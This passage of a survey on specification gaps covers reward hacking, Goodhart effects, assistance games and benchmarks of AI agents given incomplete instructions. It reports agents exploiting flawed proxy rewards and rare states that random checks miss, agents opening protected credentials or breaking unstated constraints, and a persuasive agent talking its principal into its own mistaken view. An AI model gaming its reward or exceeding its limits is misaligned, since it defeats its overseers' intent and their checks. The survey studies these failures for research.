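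Suppose that one of two default policies is worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, but nobody knows which is which. The variance of their values is 0.01. If η is 0.1, the expected reward starts at 0.5 and initially rises by only 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem also requires that the default policies sometimes differ in value. It does not apply if doing nothing is the only best uninformed policy, because there is then no other default policy to choose.

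#### A limit on search

A computational bound can have the same effect as a low λ. Suppose an agent draws n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest proxy reward. Half the plans have a true value of 0.7 and a proxy reward of 1. One in a thousand exploits a flaw in the proxy, and has a true value of 0 but a proxy reward of 2. The rest have a true value of 0.3 and a proxy reward of 0.

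| Plans examined | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 |

When the agent considers ten plans, it almost always finds a good one and rarely finds the exploit. In the three-way split of losses, the specification gap is 0.7 because the exploit, which is the best plan under the proxy, is worthless. The execution gap is −0.69 because the agent usually fails to find the exploit. A bounded agent can therefore be safe with a specification that would be disastrous for a stronger agent.

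This safety disappears if someone upgrades the agent and keeps the specification. With the same proxy, the principal gets less than half as much value from an agent that considers 1,000 plans as from one that considers 10. Tests of the 10-plan agent would give little warning, since it would find the exploit in only about one run in a hundred.

Limiting how many plans an agent examines makes it less likely to find rare successes as well as rare exploits. If one plan in a million were a medical breakthrough, an agent that examined ten plans would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it.

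### How far to optimise

To use Goldilocks' Law, a principal has to find the right amount of optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If the reward rises and then starts to fall, it will not recover, so a principal can follow Neth's advice and stop when things get worse without missing a later improvement.

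Not every imperfect proxy leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise. In its example, a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so stronger optimisation does no harm.

Keeping the agent close to its default does not guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy equal to the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the default and delivering no more true value than it does. Suppose the default policy produces an output with an error of a million once in a trillion tries.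 A policy that produces it once in 100,000 tries raises the average proxy reward by 10, but its KL divergence from the default is less than 0.001 bits.

When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the opposite happens. Relaxing the penalty on divergence then raises the true value without limit, if the true value has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested open-source reward models, which score a language model's outputs, and the results were consistent with light tails. But they warn that the errors are probably not independent of the true value and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

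#### Matching optimisation to data

The right amount of optimisation also depends on how much the principal has told the agent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a reward that an agent learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses. They also assume independent rewards, here following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a limit K on KL divergence from the default, the expected gain is at most

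σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)}),

where q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. The term with M arises because the comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent knows nothing about the others.

If q is 1 and K is not the constraint, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, to 300,000, raises that limit by 37%, to 5.2σ. Doubling the 3.8σ limit would take about a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with the logarithm of M. For an agent that picks the best of N candidates, K is roughly ln N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify examining about ten times as many candidates.

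They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward achieved, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the results for that model show sharply diminishing returns but barely distinguish between the two curves.

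In this model, ignorance limits the gain but does not cause a catastrophe, because Aouad and colleagues assume that an untested response is on average as good as the default. An agent that allows properly for its uncertainty therefore never expects to do worse than the default. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that an arbitrary outcome is far worse than the default. The milder assumption suits an agent that chooses among ordinary answers from a language model, but the harsher one fits better when an agent can bring about situations unlike anything people have seen.

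### Fixed and revised objectives

Theorem 1 applies to an objective that the designer writes once, before the agent learns about its environment. The designer has to list a thousand alternatives because it does not know which will be attainable. If the agent could first find out what is attainable and then ask, the designer would not need the list.

In the earlier example, where one outcome in a hundred is good, an agent could describe attainable outcomes one at a time and ask whether each is good. If it stopped at the first yes, or after 69 questions, it would find a good outcome half the time and ask 50 questions on average. Most answers would be a predictable no, so together they would carry only about 4 bits, compared with 2,330 for the list. But if only one outcome in a million were good, the agent would need about 500,000 questions on average. Asking avoids the problem of attainability,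 but the agent still needs some idea of what to propose, and the principal must be able to judge an outcome from a description.

Van Roy makes a similar point with the story of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. A genie that knew it was uncertain about the king's preferences could have asked whether he meant food too. Watching the agent also helps. Van Roy describes an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge in which an agent learned a reward from people's choices between clips of play. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. Someone watching could see the problem at once, even if nobody had predicted it.

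*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for correcting a proxy reward function. The designer writes the proxy, an agent optimises it, and people compare the agent's behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. Their preferences show where the proxy needs repair. On benchmark tasks designed to invite reward hacking, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone.

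*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that a proposal to revise an agent's reward function during learning, using feedback such as users' satisfaction, will not work. One difficulty is that if the agent's overall goal is to maximise satisfaction ratings, those ratings are by definition part of the outcome. The rule for revising the reward is then itself a fixed objective, and Theorem 1 could apply to it. To avoid this, the principal has to be able to correct the objective without the agent treating the principal's approval as a score to maximise.

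## Inferring and agreeing on what the principal wants

Instead of taking its instructions literally, an agent can treat them as evidence of what the principal wants and combine them with what it knows about the situation in which the principal wrote them. A good inference produces a negative communication gap, which makes up for some of what the specification left out, but a bad inference adds a new error to the specification's existing one.

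### Reading a reward function as evidence

A designer writes a reward function with a particular environment in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward function favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered.

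The paper assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces in the surroundings she had in mind is good by her true standards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that w is her true reward function:

P(w | what she wrote) ∝ P(w) × exp(βV(w)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w. V(w) is the value, under w, of the behaviour that her written function produces in the original surroundings. β measures her skill at writing reward functions, as modelled by the robot. Z(w) is the sum of exp(βV) over every function she could have written, which stops the rule from favouring a w that assigns high value to all behaviour.

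Suppose the original map has two routes to the target. One crosses two tiles of grass, and the other is a dirt detour with two extra steps, each costing 1. A grass tile truly costs either 2 or nothing, a lava tile costs either 10 or nothing, and the robot considers all four combinations equally likely. Alice could have written any of the four. She writes 2 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the detour. With β = 1, the update gives:

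| True cost of grass | True cost of lava | Value of detour | Value of grass route | Probability after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | −2 | −4 | 44% |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 44% |
| 0 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6% |

The probability that grass is costly rises from 50% to 88%. The probability that lava is costly stays at 50%, because the map had no lava and any penalty for it would have produced the same behaviour. So the robot learns nothing from the zero Alice wrote.

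The robot must also use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose that on a new map, crossing one lava tile saves six steps. A literal robot crosses. A robot that maximises expected reward also crosses, because the average penalty for the lava is 5 and the penalty for the detour is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions, under which the penalty for the lava is 10, so it takes the detour.

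In their simulations, this approach avoided lava much better than taking the reward literally, even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical readings per tile. Both approaches did worse when the robot first had to classify each tile as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could then mistake lava for a target, and the cautious robot had to draw its inferences from the classifier's output, which is harder than using the raw readings.

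The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. The robot could avoid this by asking Alice, and the next section looks at evidence on whether AI agents ask when they should. The method also fails if none of the candidate reward functions is close to the true one, and computing Z(w) exactly requires working out how the robot would behave under every function Alice could have written.

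In the supplier example, the update depends on which suppliers the manufacturer had in mind. If those suppliers all had similar defect rates, the manufacturer's silence about defects is uninformative, and a cautious agent would avoid supplier B. If their defect rates varied widely, the silence is some evidence that the manufacturer does not care about defects. An agent that sees only the criterion cannot tell which situation it is in.

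### A game between principal and agent

In inverse reward design, the principal acts once, by writing a reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a continuing interaction, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, such as which meal the human wants. Both know how likely each θ is and see each other's actions. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human to reveal it.

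In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An agent that assumes people always do what is immediately best for them will misread someone who is trying to teach it.

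The paper's method for finding the best pair of strategies uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see everything relevant, in this case θ. The coordinator needs to remember only the current state of the world and the robot's beliefs about θ.

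Problems in which several cooperating players see different things are NEXP-complete in general, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. The reduction to a POMDP lowers the complexity by an exponential factor, but the POMDP is still hard because the coordinator has to choose among hᵏ rules for mapping θ to a human action, where h is the number of human actions and k is the number of possible values of θ.

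Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a cooking game with two ingredients, where each player can add either ingredient or wait. Six recipes give 3⁶ = 729 rules. The standard exact method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory at four. Because the planner already has the robot's response to each human action, Malik and colleagues' method can work out the human's best action for each recipe separately and ignore all the other rules. It solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

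Recent work handles far larger games by giving up exact solutions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house the player wanted. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. A neural network predicts the player's actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

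A simulated player working alone took about 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%. The assistant built 27% of the house, while assistants trained with standard reinforcement learning, which had to learn prediction and action together, built at most 7%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The assistant can generalise from a few blocks because the houses resemble one another. It is not yet known how well the method works for goals with less visible structure.

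#### Coordinating without a plan

The 2016 paper's solution assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies before the human learns θ. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that this agreement can matter greatly when a person who is still learning which option is best uses actions purely as a code. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the robot decodes the actions as the person intends, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes them differently.

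In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a human and an assistant can learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. The human's preference may change each round, and the assistant sees only the human's action and the resulting reward. Ten preferences and ten actions on each side give 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, but their algorithms run in polynomial time. The algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair, minus a shortfall that grows with T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds increases 16-fold.

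The human's algorithm rarely changes strategy, which gives the assistant time to adapt. If both sides start with a shared codebook, the total shortfall grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. But no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Coordination can therefore be computationally hard even when both sides have identical interests.

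### Mistaking acting for teaching

An agent that learns from behaviour needs a model of the person, and the model can be wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the last.

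A person who wants A and thinks only about the task always places a block at the side. If they want B, either position is equally good, so they choose at random. Suppose one person in four wants A, and the robot knows this. If it sees a block at the side and assumes the person is thinking only about the task, the probability it assigns to A rises from 25% to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%. B is still more likely, so the robot completes B. It also completes B if the person puts the block on top, so someone who wants A can do nothing to get it.

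A robot that assumes the person is teaching takes a block at the side to mean the person wants A, and a block on top to mean they want B. If the person follows this convention, the robot always builds the right shape. But a person who wants B and is acting literally puts the block at the side half the time, and then the robot builds A. The table shows how often people get the shape they want.

| | Person acts literally | Person teaches |
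|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes literal behaviour | 75% | 75% |
| Robot assumes teaching | 62.5% | 100% |

The worst result comes from treating literal behaviour as teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game where both sides have the same payoff, this mistake is never better than treating teaching as literal behaviour. A robot that assumes literal behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher chose her behaviour to improve on the literal person's. With a literal person, that robot does at least as well as any other, including one that assumes teaching, because it was designed for literal behaviour.

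The theorem shows which of the two mistakes is worse, but not which assumption to make. In the block example, assuming that people teach is better if more than a third of them do. Milli and Dragan therefore tested both assumptions on demonstrations by 60 people who moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person points. Some people earned points only for themselves, while others also earned points if a learner did well after watching them.

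The robot that assumed teaching did worse on literal demonstrations, as the theorem predicts. It also did slightly worse on demonstrations by people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model fitted only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. Simulating this mixture lowered the robot's accuracy to 90%, which was too small a drop to explain the result. People must also have departed from the model in other ways.

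Giving the robot a model that predicts people's behaviour better may not help it infer their goals. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observations in which one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, yet is worse at inferring goals. The first model is better at predicting behaviour that already reveals the goal but worse at predicting ambiguous behaviour, where the inference matters.

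Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that assumes it is being taught gives people more control. In the block example, someone who knows the convention can get either shape from this robot but only B from the literal one. They also prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They model idealised people, however, so the proof does not overturn the findings from real demonstrations. Their argument is still a good reason to tell users how the agent will interpret them.

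### What agreement costs

Assistance games start from a shared prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops this assumption and analyzes how much the parties must communicate before their expectations match. The model has N parties, which may be people or AI systems, and M objectives. Each objective is a function that scores every possible state of a task between 0 and 1. The parties have different priors and private information, and they update their beliefs as they exchange messages.

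They agree when, for every objective, any two parties' expected scores differ by at most a tolerance ε, except with a failure probability of at most δ. If the manufacturer expects a part to score 0.62 and the agent expects 0.60, they agree at ε = 0.05. A further quantity, ν, measures how far apart the priors are. It is 0.1 if one party considers two outcomes equally likely and the other thinks they are 55% and 45% likely.

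Nayebi proves that some combinations of objectives and priors require on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits,

however much computing power the parties have. Roughly, the cost grows with the number of objectives, the number of pairs of parties, and the number of digits to which they must agree.

A stronger bound applies to parties that first construct a common prior in a particular way and whose beliefs shift only gradually with each bit. In some cases, these parties need on the order of M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)] bits, where D is the number of possible states in the smallest task. The table uses base-2 logarithms, ν = 0.1, and a value of 1 for the unknown constants.

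| Objectives M | Parties N | Tolerance ε | States D | General bound (bits) | Bound with states (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 266 | 4,266 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 532 | 4,532 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 26,575 | 426,575 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 664,386 | 10.7 million |
| 10 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 million | 266 | 4.0 million |

These figures show how the bounds scale, but the true minimums could be much larger or smaller. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter only doubles the general bound, while having fifty times as many parties multiplies it by 2,500. The number of states matters most in the stronger bound, because each yes-or-no feature added to a task doubles that number.

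For the upper bound, Nayebi gives a procedure that always reaches agreement within on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages,

where D is now the number of states in the largest task. For the first row of the table, with δ = 0.05 and the constants again set to 1, this is about 512 billion messages, nearly all from the second term. Such a large gap says little about what a small group would actually need. When D is large enough, the first term dominates, and the procedure then grows with the number of states at the same rate as the stronger lower bound. The upper bound still holds if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low".

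#### When the parties are bounded

Real parties cannot update their beliefs perfectly. In Nayebi's bounded version, they can only score individual states and draw samples from one another's beliefs, and their messages are noisy. They still reach agreement, but the upper bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states. If the parties must be hard for an observer to tell from perfect reasoners, the bound is a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros, even for two parties with one objective, a common prior and very loose tolerances.

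That number is an upper bound, so bounded parties may need far less time. However, Nayebi also proves a lower bound for methods that rely on samples drawn in advance. If two parties' priors differ by ν, some cases require on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. When the difference lies in one extremely rare state, the number of samples can grow exponentially with D.

Suppose a disastrous state occurs in one case in a million. A review of 10,000 random cases has a 1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about three million cases. Agreeing on expected scores doesn't help either, because scores lie between 0 and 1, so the disastrous state can change an expected score by at most one millionth. Two parties can agree on expected scores to within 0.01 while completely disagreeing about the disaster, unless they treat avoiding it as a separate objective.

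Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space. The sampling argument alone supports only the narrower claim that random checks will miss rare states. To exploit such a state, an agent must be able to find and reach it, which is more likely if it searches for high scores than if it visits states at random. Nayebi's recommendation to concentrate checks on the states where failure would be most serious follows from either claim, but applying it requires knowing which states those are.

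### Ordinary tasks

The lower bounds show that some combinations of objectives and priors are difficult, but not that buying a component or writing a report is one of them.

Objectives in ordinary work are usually related. Suppose a firm rates 1,000 parts, and each rating is a known weighted average of the same five attributes. If two parties agree to within ε on the expected value of every attribute, they also agree to within ε on all 1,000 ratings. They need to discuss only five objectives, so the general formula gives 133 bits instead of 26,575. This works only if both parties use the same weights. If every part has exceptions that depend on where the firm uses it, much of the saving disappears.

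Shared background can help even more. An earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two parties with a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of states. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000, again ignoring the constant. Two colleagues in the same purchasing department probably have nearly the same prior. A language model shares much general background with its users but may have no information about the firm, so its priors could differ greatly from theirs on the few questions that matter, even if they are close on most others.

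The parties may not need to agree on expected scores. If the manufacturer rates suppliers A and B at 10 and 6, and the agent rates them at 9 and 3, both choose A. Nayebi notes that the model can represent this by making the choice of action the objective. The general bound still grows with the number of separate choices, which supports the paper's advice to settle on a small set of values, but it grows only in proportion to that number. With the bound's constant set to 1, a million unrelated objectives between two parties come to about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes. A computer can send that in a moment, but a person answering yes-or-no questions every evening could not supply it in a lifetime.

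### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Nayebi's criterion compares the parties' expectations with each other, not with the facts. If the manufacturer and the agent both expect a part to score 0.8 and it deserves 0.1, they still meet the criterion perfectly. In the model, the parties change their minds only in response to honest information, but in practice a persuasive agent could reach agreement by talking the principal into its own mistaken view.

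The functions that the parties evaluate are also given from the start. As with debate, if a function covers only price and delivery, complete agreement about it still leads to choosing supplier B.

Assistance games set a higher standard, because the robot receives the human's actual reward and gains nothing from agreement alone. They do this by assuming that the human knows θ. But a manufacturer that has never received a faulty part may not know what one would cost. Its behaviour would then show little concern about defects, and an agent that inferred its preferences perfectly would still buy from B.

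## What AI agents do with incomplete instructions

In an assistance game, the agent knows it is uncertain about what the principal wants and has a reason to find out. Several research groups have tested how real AI agents behave when their instructions leave something out. They usually take a task with complete instructions, remove part of the instructions or make it vague, and score the results against the original version. The complete instructions stand in for the intended objective, and the altered instructions are the specified objective. An agent's score with the complete instructions shows how much it loses through poor execution, so any further drop comes from the change to the instructions.

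### Unclear goals, inputs and constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 office and computing tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a folder. Each task has six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context mainly means inputs, such as which data to use. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the agent is asked for a suitable summary of the file, and when the goal is missing, it is told only where the file is.

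The experiment tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3). Each ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. Three runs of every combination gave 20,160 runs in total, each limited to five minutes. A run is complete if it produces the required result through the required steps. It is compliant if it breaks none of the original constraints, including any that the agent never saw.

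| What was unclear | Complete | Compliant | Both | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
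| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal or context was unclear. When constraints were missing, they asked a question in only 4.9% of runs and finished as often as with full instructions, but every completed run broke a constraint. A likely reason is that an agent cannot write a file without knowing what to put in it, but it can finish a task after opening a document it should have left alone.

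Leaving the task unfinished was sensible in some runs. With Codex and GLM-5.3, 112 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished but compliant, and in 55 of them the agent had asked for more information.

The 4.7% figure does not show how often agents ignore unstated limits, because the altered instructions did more than omit a rule. In the meeting task, the complete version forbids opening a packet of protected credentials, and the tool's description says that the agent does not need it. The missing-constraint version drops both warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet has followed its instructions, so the loss is almost entirely a specification gap that the researchers created.

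The ambiguous version shows more about how agents read instructions. It still forbids retrieving clearly secret material, but it describes the packet as something used to complete the submission. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke a constraint in 53.4% of runs and asked a question in 5.8%. A more careful agent could have asked whether the ban covered the packet, so part of this loss is a communication gap.

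Models' performance with complete instructions did not predict their performance with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates on the complete tasks but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when instructions were incomplete. How often agents asked questions also depended on the harness. With incomplete instructions, agents in NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

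The agents' questions went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because so few of those runs contained a question. The estimates probably overstate the benefit, since real answers may be incomplete and an agent may have already broken a constraint before asking.

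### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to notice that an instruction is incomplete before it can ask for clarification. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) call a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not settle which actions the user intended. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of the words alone. For example, "Send the report to Sam" is underspecified if the firm has two Sams, but not if it has only one.

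They sort misaligned actions into three types:

- wrong tool: the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and it sends him money;
- wrong value: the agent picks the right tool but enters $300;
- unjustified interpretation: the user asks the agent to "handle" a payment request, and it pays, although the user might have wanted to decline.

An agent that sends money when told to request it has either misread a clear instruction or made a slip in carrying it out, so the specification did not cause the error. If the user only asks the agent to "handle" a payment request, the specification leaves open whether to pay it, and an agent that pays is guessing.

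She and colleagues tested how often agents guess by running GPT-5 on 188 test cases in which the agent lacked information it needed. Two of them labelled the runs by hand and discarded six unsuitable cases. Of the remaining 182 runs, 148 (81%) contained a misaligned action. Because they chose cases with missing information, the result doesn't show how often users leave such gaps.

The proposed remedy, ProvenanceGuard, checks any action that would change something outside the agent before the agent carries it out. A language model tries to trace the choice of tool and each value passed to it back to the request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. Then, without being given the agent's proposal, the model looks for actions that the context would support. If it finds more than one, the guard blocks the proposed action, and the agent can ask the user.

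Models asked directly whether an action was misaligned missed 44.3% of the misaligned runs, averaged over 11 models, while the guard missed 2.1%. GPT-5 missed 27.3% when asked directly and 2.6% as part of the guard. A model that often acts on unjustified guesses can therefore recognise most of them when a procedure makes it look for alternatives. The guard did less well on a second benchmark with a broader mix of errors, where it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4% for asking directly.

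The guard tests whether another action fits the context, but not whether the user would care which action the agent takes. If two identical meeting rooms are free, a request to book one is underspecified by this test, although a question would only waste the user's time. The evidence on needless interruptions is thin. The guard interrupted 14.5% of runs that the researchers labelled aligned, compared with 10.9% for direct questioning, but there were only 34 such runs. On the second benchmark, it interrupted 13.0% of successful runs, compared with 31.2% for direct questioning.

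### Whether asking recovers the loss

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask questions about incomplete instructions. They created 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks by deleting one or two details from each. A language model with the original instructions played the user and answered only questions about the deleted details.

The results below are for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

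| Model | Complete instructions | Details deleted | Details deleted, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered about 40% to 70% of the lost performance. Because the models could do nearly all these tasks with full instructions, poor execution explains little of the initial drop. But the size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, since for half of the 100 they picked deletions that had made every trial run fail.

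On TheAgentCompany, a simulation of office work, asking questions raised success rates by only four to seven percentage points. Even with complete instructions, the models solved 54% to 69% of the tasks, and answers do not help with tasks an agent cannot do. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its success rate stayed at 79%.

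Agents also asked poor questions. A language model reviewed the questions and judged that, of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any, 97% had problems with question quality and 38% included unnecessary questions. The most common fault across the models was combining several questions into one. Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was very busy. When told the user was busy, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs instead of 266, and the gain in partial credit was 16.7 points instead of 25.6.

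Describing a detail vaguely can do more harm than leaving it out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong guess, but when the detail was omitted, they sometimes asked a question. The estimates by Huang and colleagues fit this pattern for goals. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but they asked questions more than twice as often. With answers, their estimated success was higher for missing goals (36.6%) than for ambiguous ones (31.6%).

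Training can improve both how often agents ask and what they ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked before answering 85.6% of underspecified instructions in the IN3 benchmark. Across both complete and incomplete instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask about software tasks, rewarding relevant questions that a typical user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. This was 88% of the success rate with full instructions, so most of the remaining failures were in execution. Asking more questions often brought no improvement and sometimes led to worse results.

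All these gains depend on a user who can answer. The simulated user in Pu and colleagues' study had the missing detail and replied at once. The manufacturer in the supplier example might have no answer. Deleting a detail from finished instructions creates a gap that one correct answer can close, so it does not test what happens when the principal has not yet worked out what it wants.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

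People often explain a task over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them the same information either all at once or in parts over a simulated conversation. The models performed 39% worse on average when the information came in parts. They guessed at details they had not yet received, produced a full answer too early, and then relied on that answer too heavily when later messages contradicted it.

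The study measures a model's best results separately from its consistency. The best results fell somewhat, while the gap between the best and worst results grew much more. The specification was complete by the end of the conversation, and the same models did far better when given the same tasks in a single message, so neither missing information nor lack of ability was the main problem. Most of the loss is best described as a communication gap, in which the model misreads the task early and keeps that misreading even after receiving the information that should have corrected it.

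*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were unusually passive. When the model made a wrong assumption, a real user might have pointed it out, but the simulated users kept supplying details. The paper recovers much of the lost performance by rewriting the input before the model answers. This supports the view that the loss comes from communication, since rewriting changes what the model reads but not its ability.

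Neither paper shows that an instruction loses its effect over days of work. An agent on a long task eventually fills its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Its software then commonly replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which creates the same problem as passing the task to another agent.

### Handing the task to another agent

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds software by delegating the coding to a second agent. In one case, the finished program was to read a contract from a field called "file_data". The coding agent did not receive that name, so it wrote a program that looked for "content", "data" or "b64" and never saw the contract. The benchmark sorts such failures into three types that closely match the three gaps:

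- a hand-off loss, where the first agent knew the detail but did not pass it on (a communication gap);
- an elicitation gap, where the first agent never obtained the detail (a specification gap that a question might have closed);
- an implementation error, where the coding agent had the detail and still got it wrong (an execution gap).

#### Requirements that turn into remarks

A handoff can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a summary to a vendor but lacks the necessary security approval. A reviewing agent notices this, but the handoff note describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

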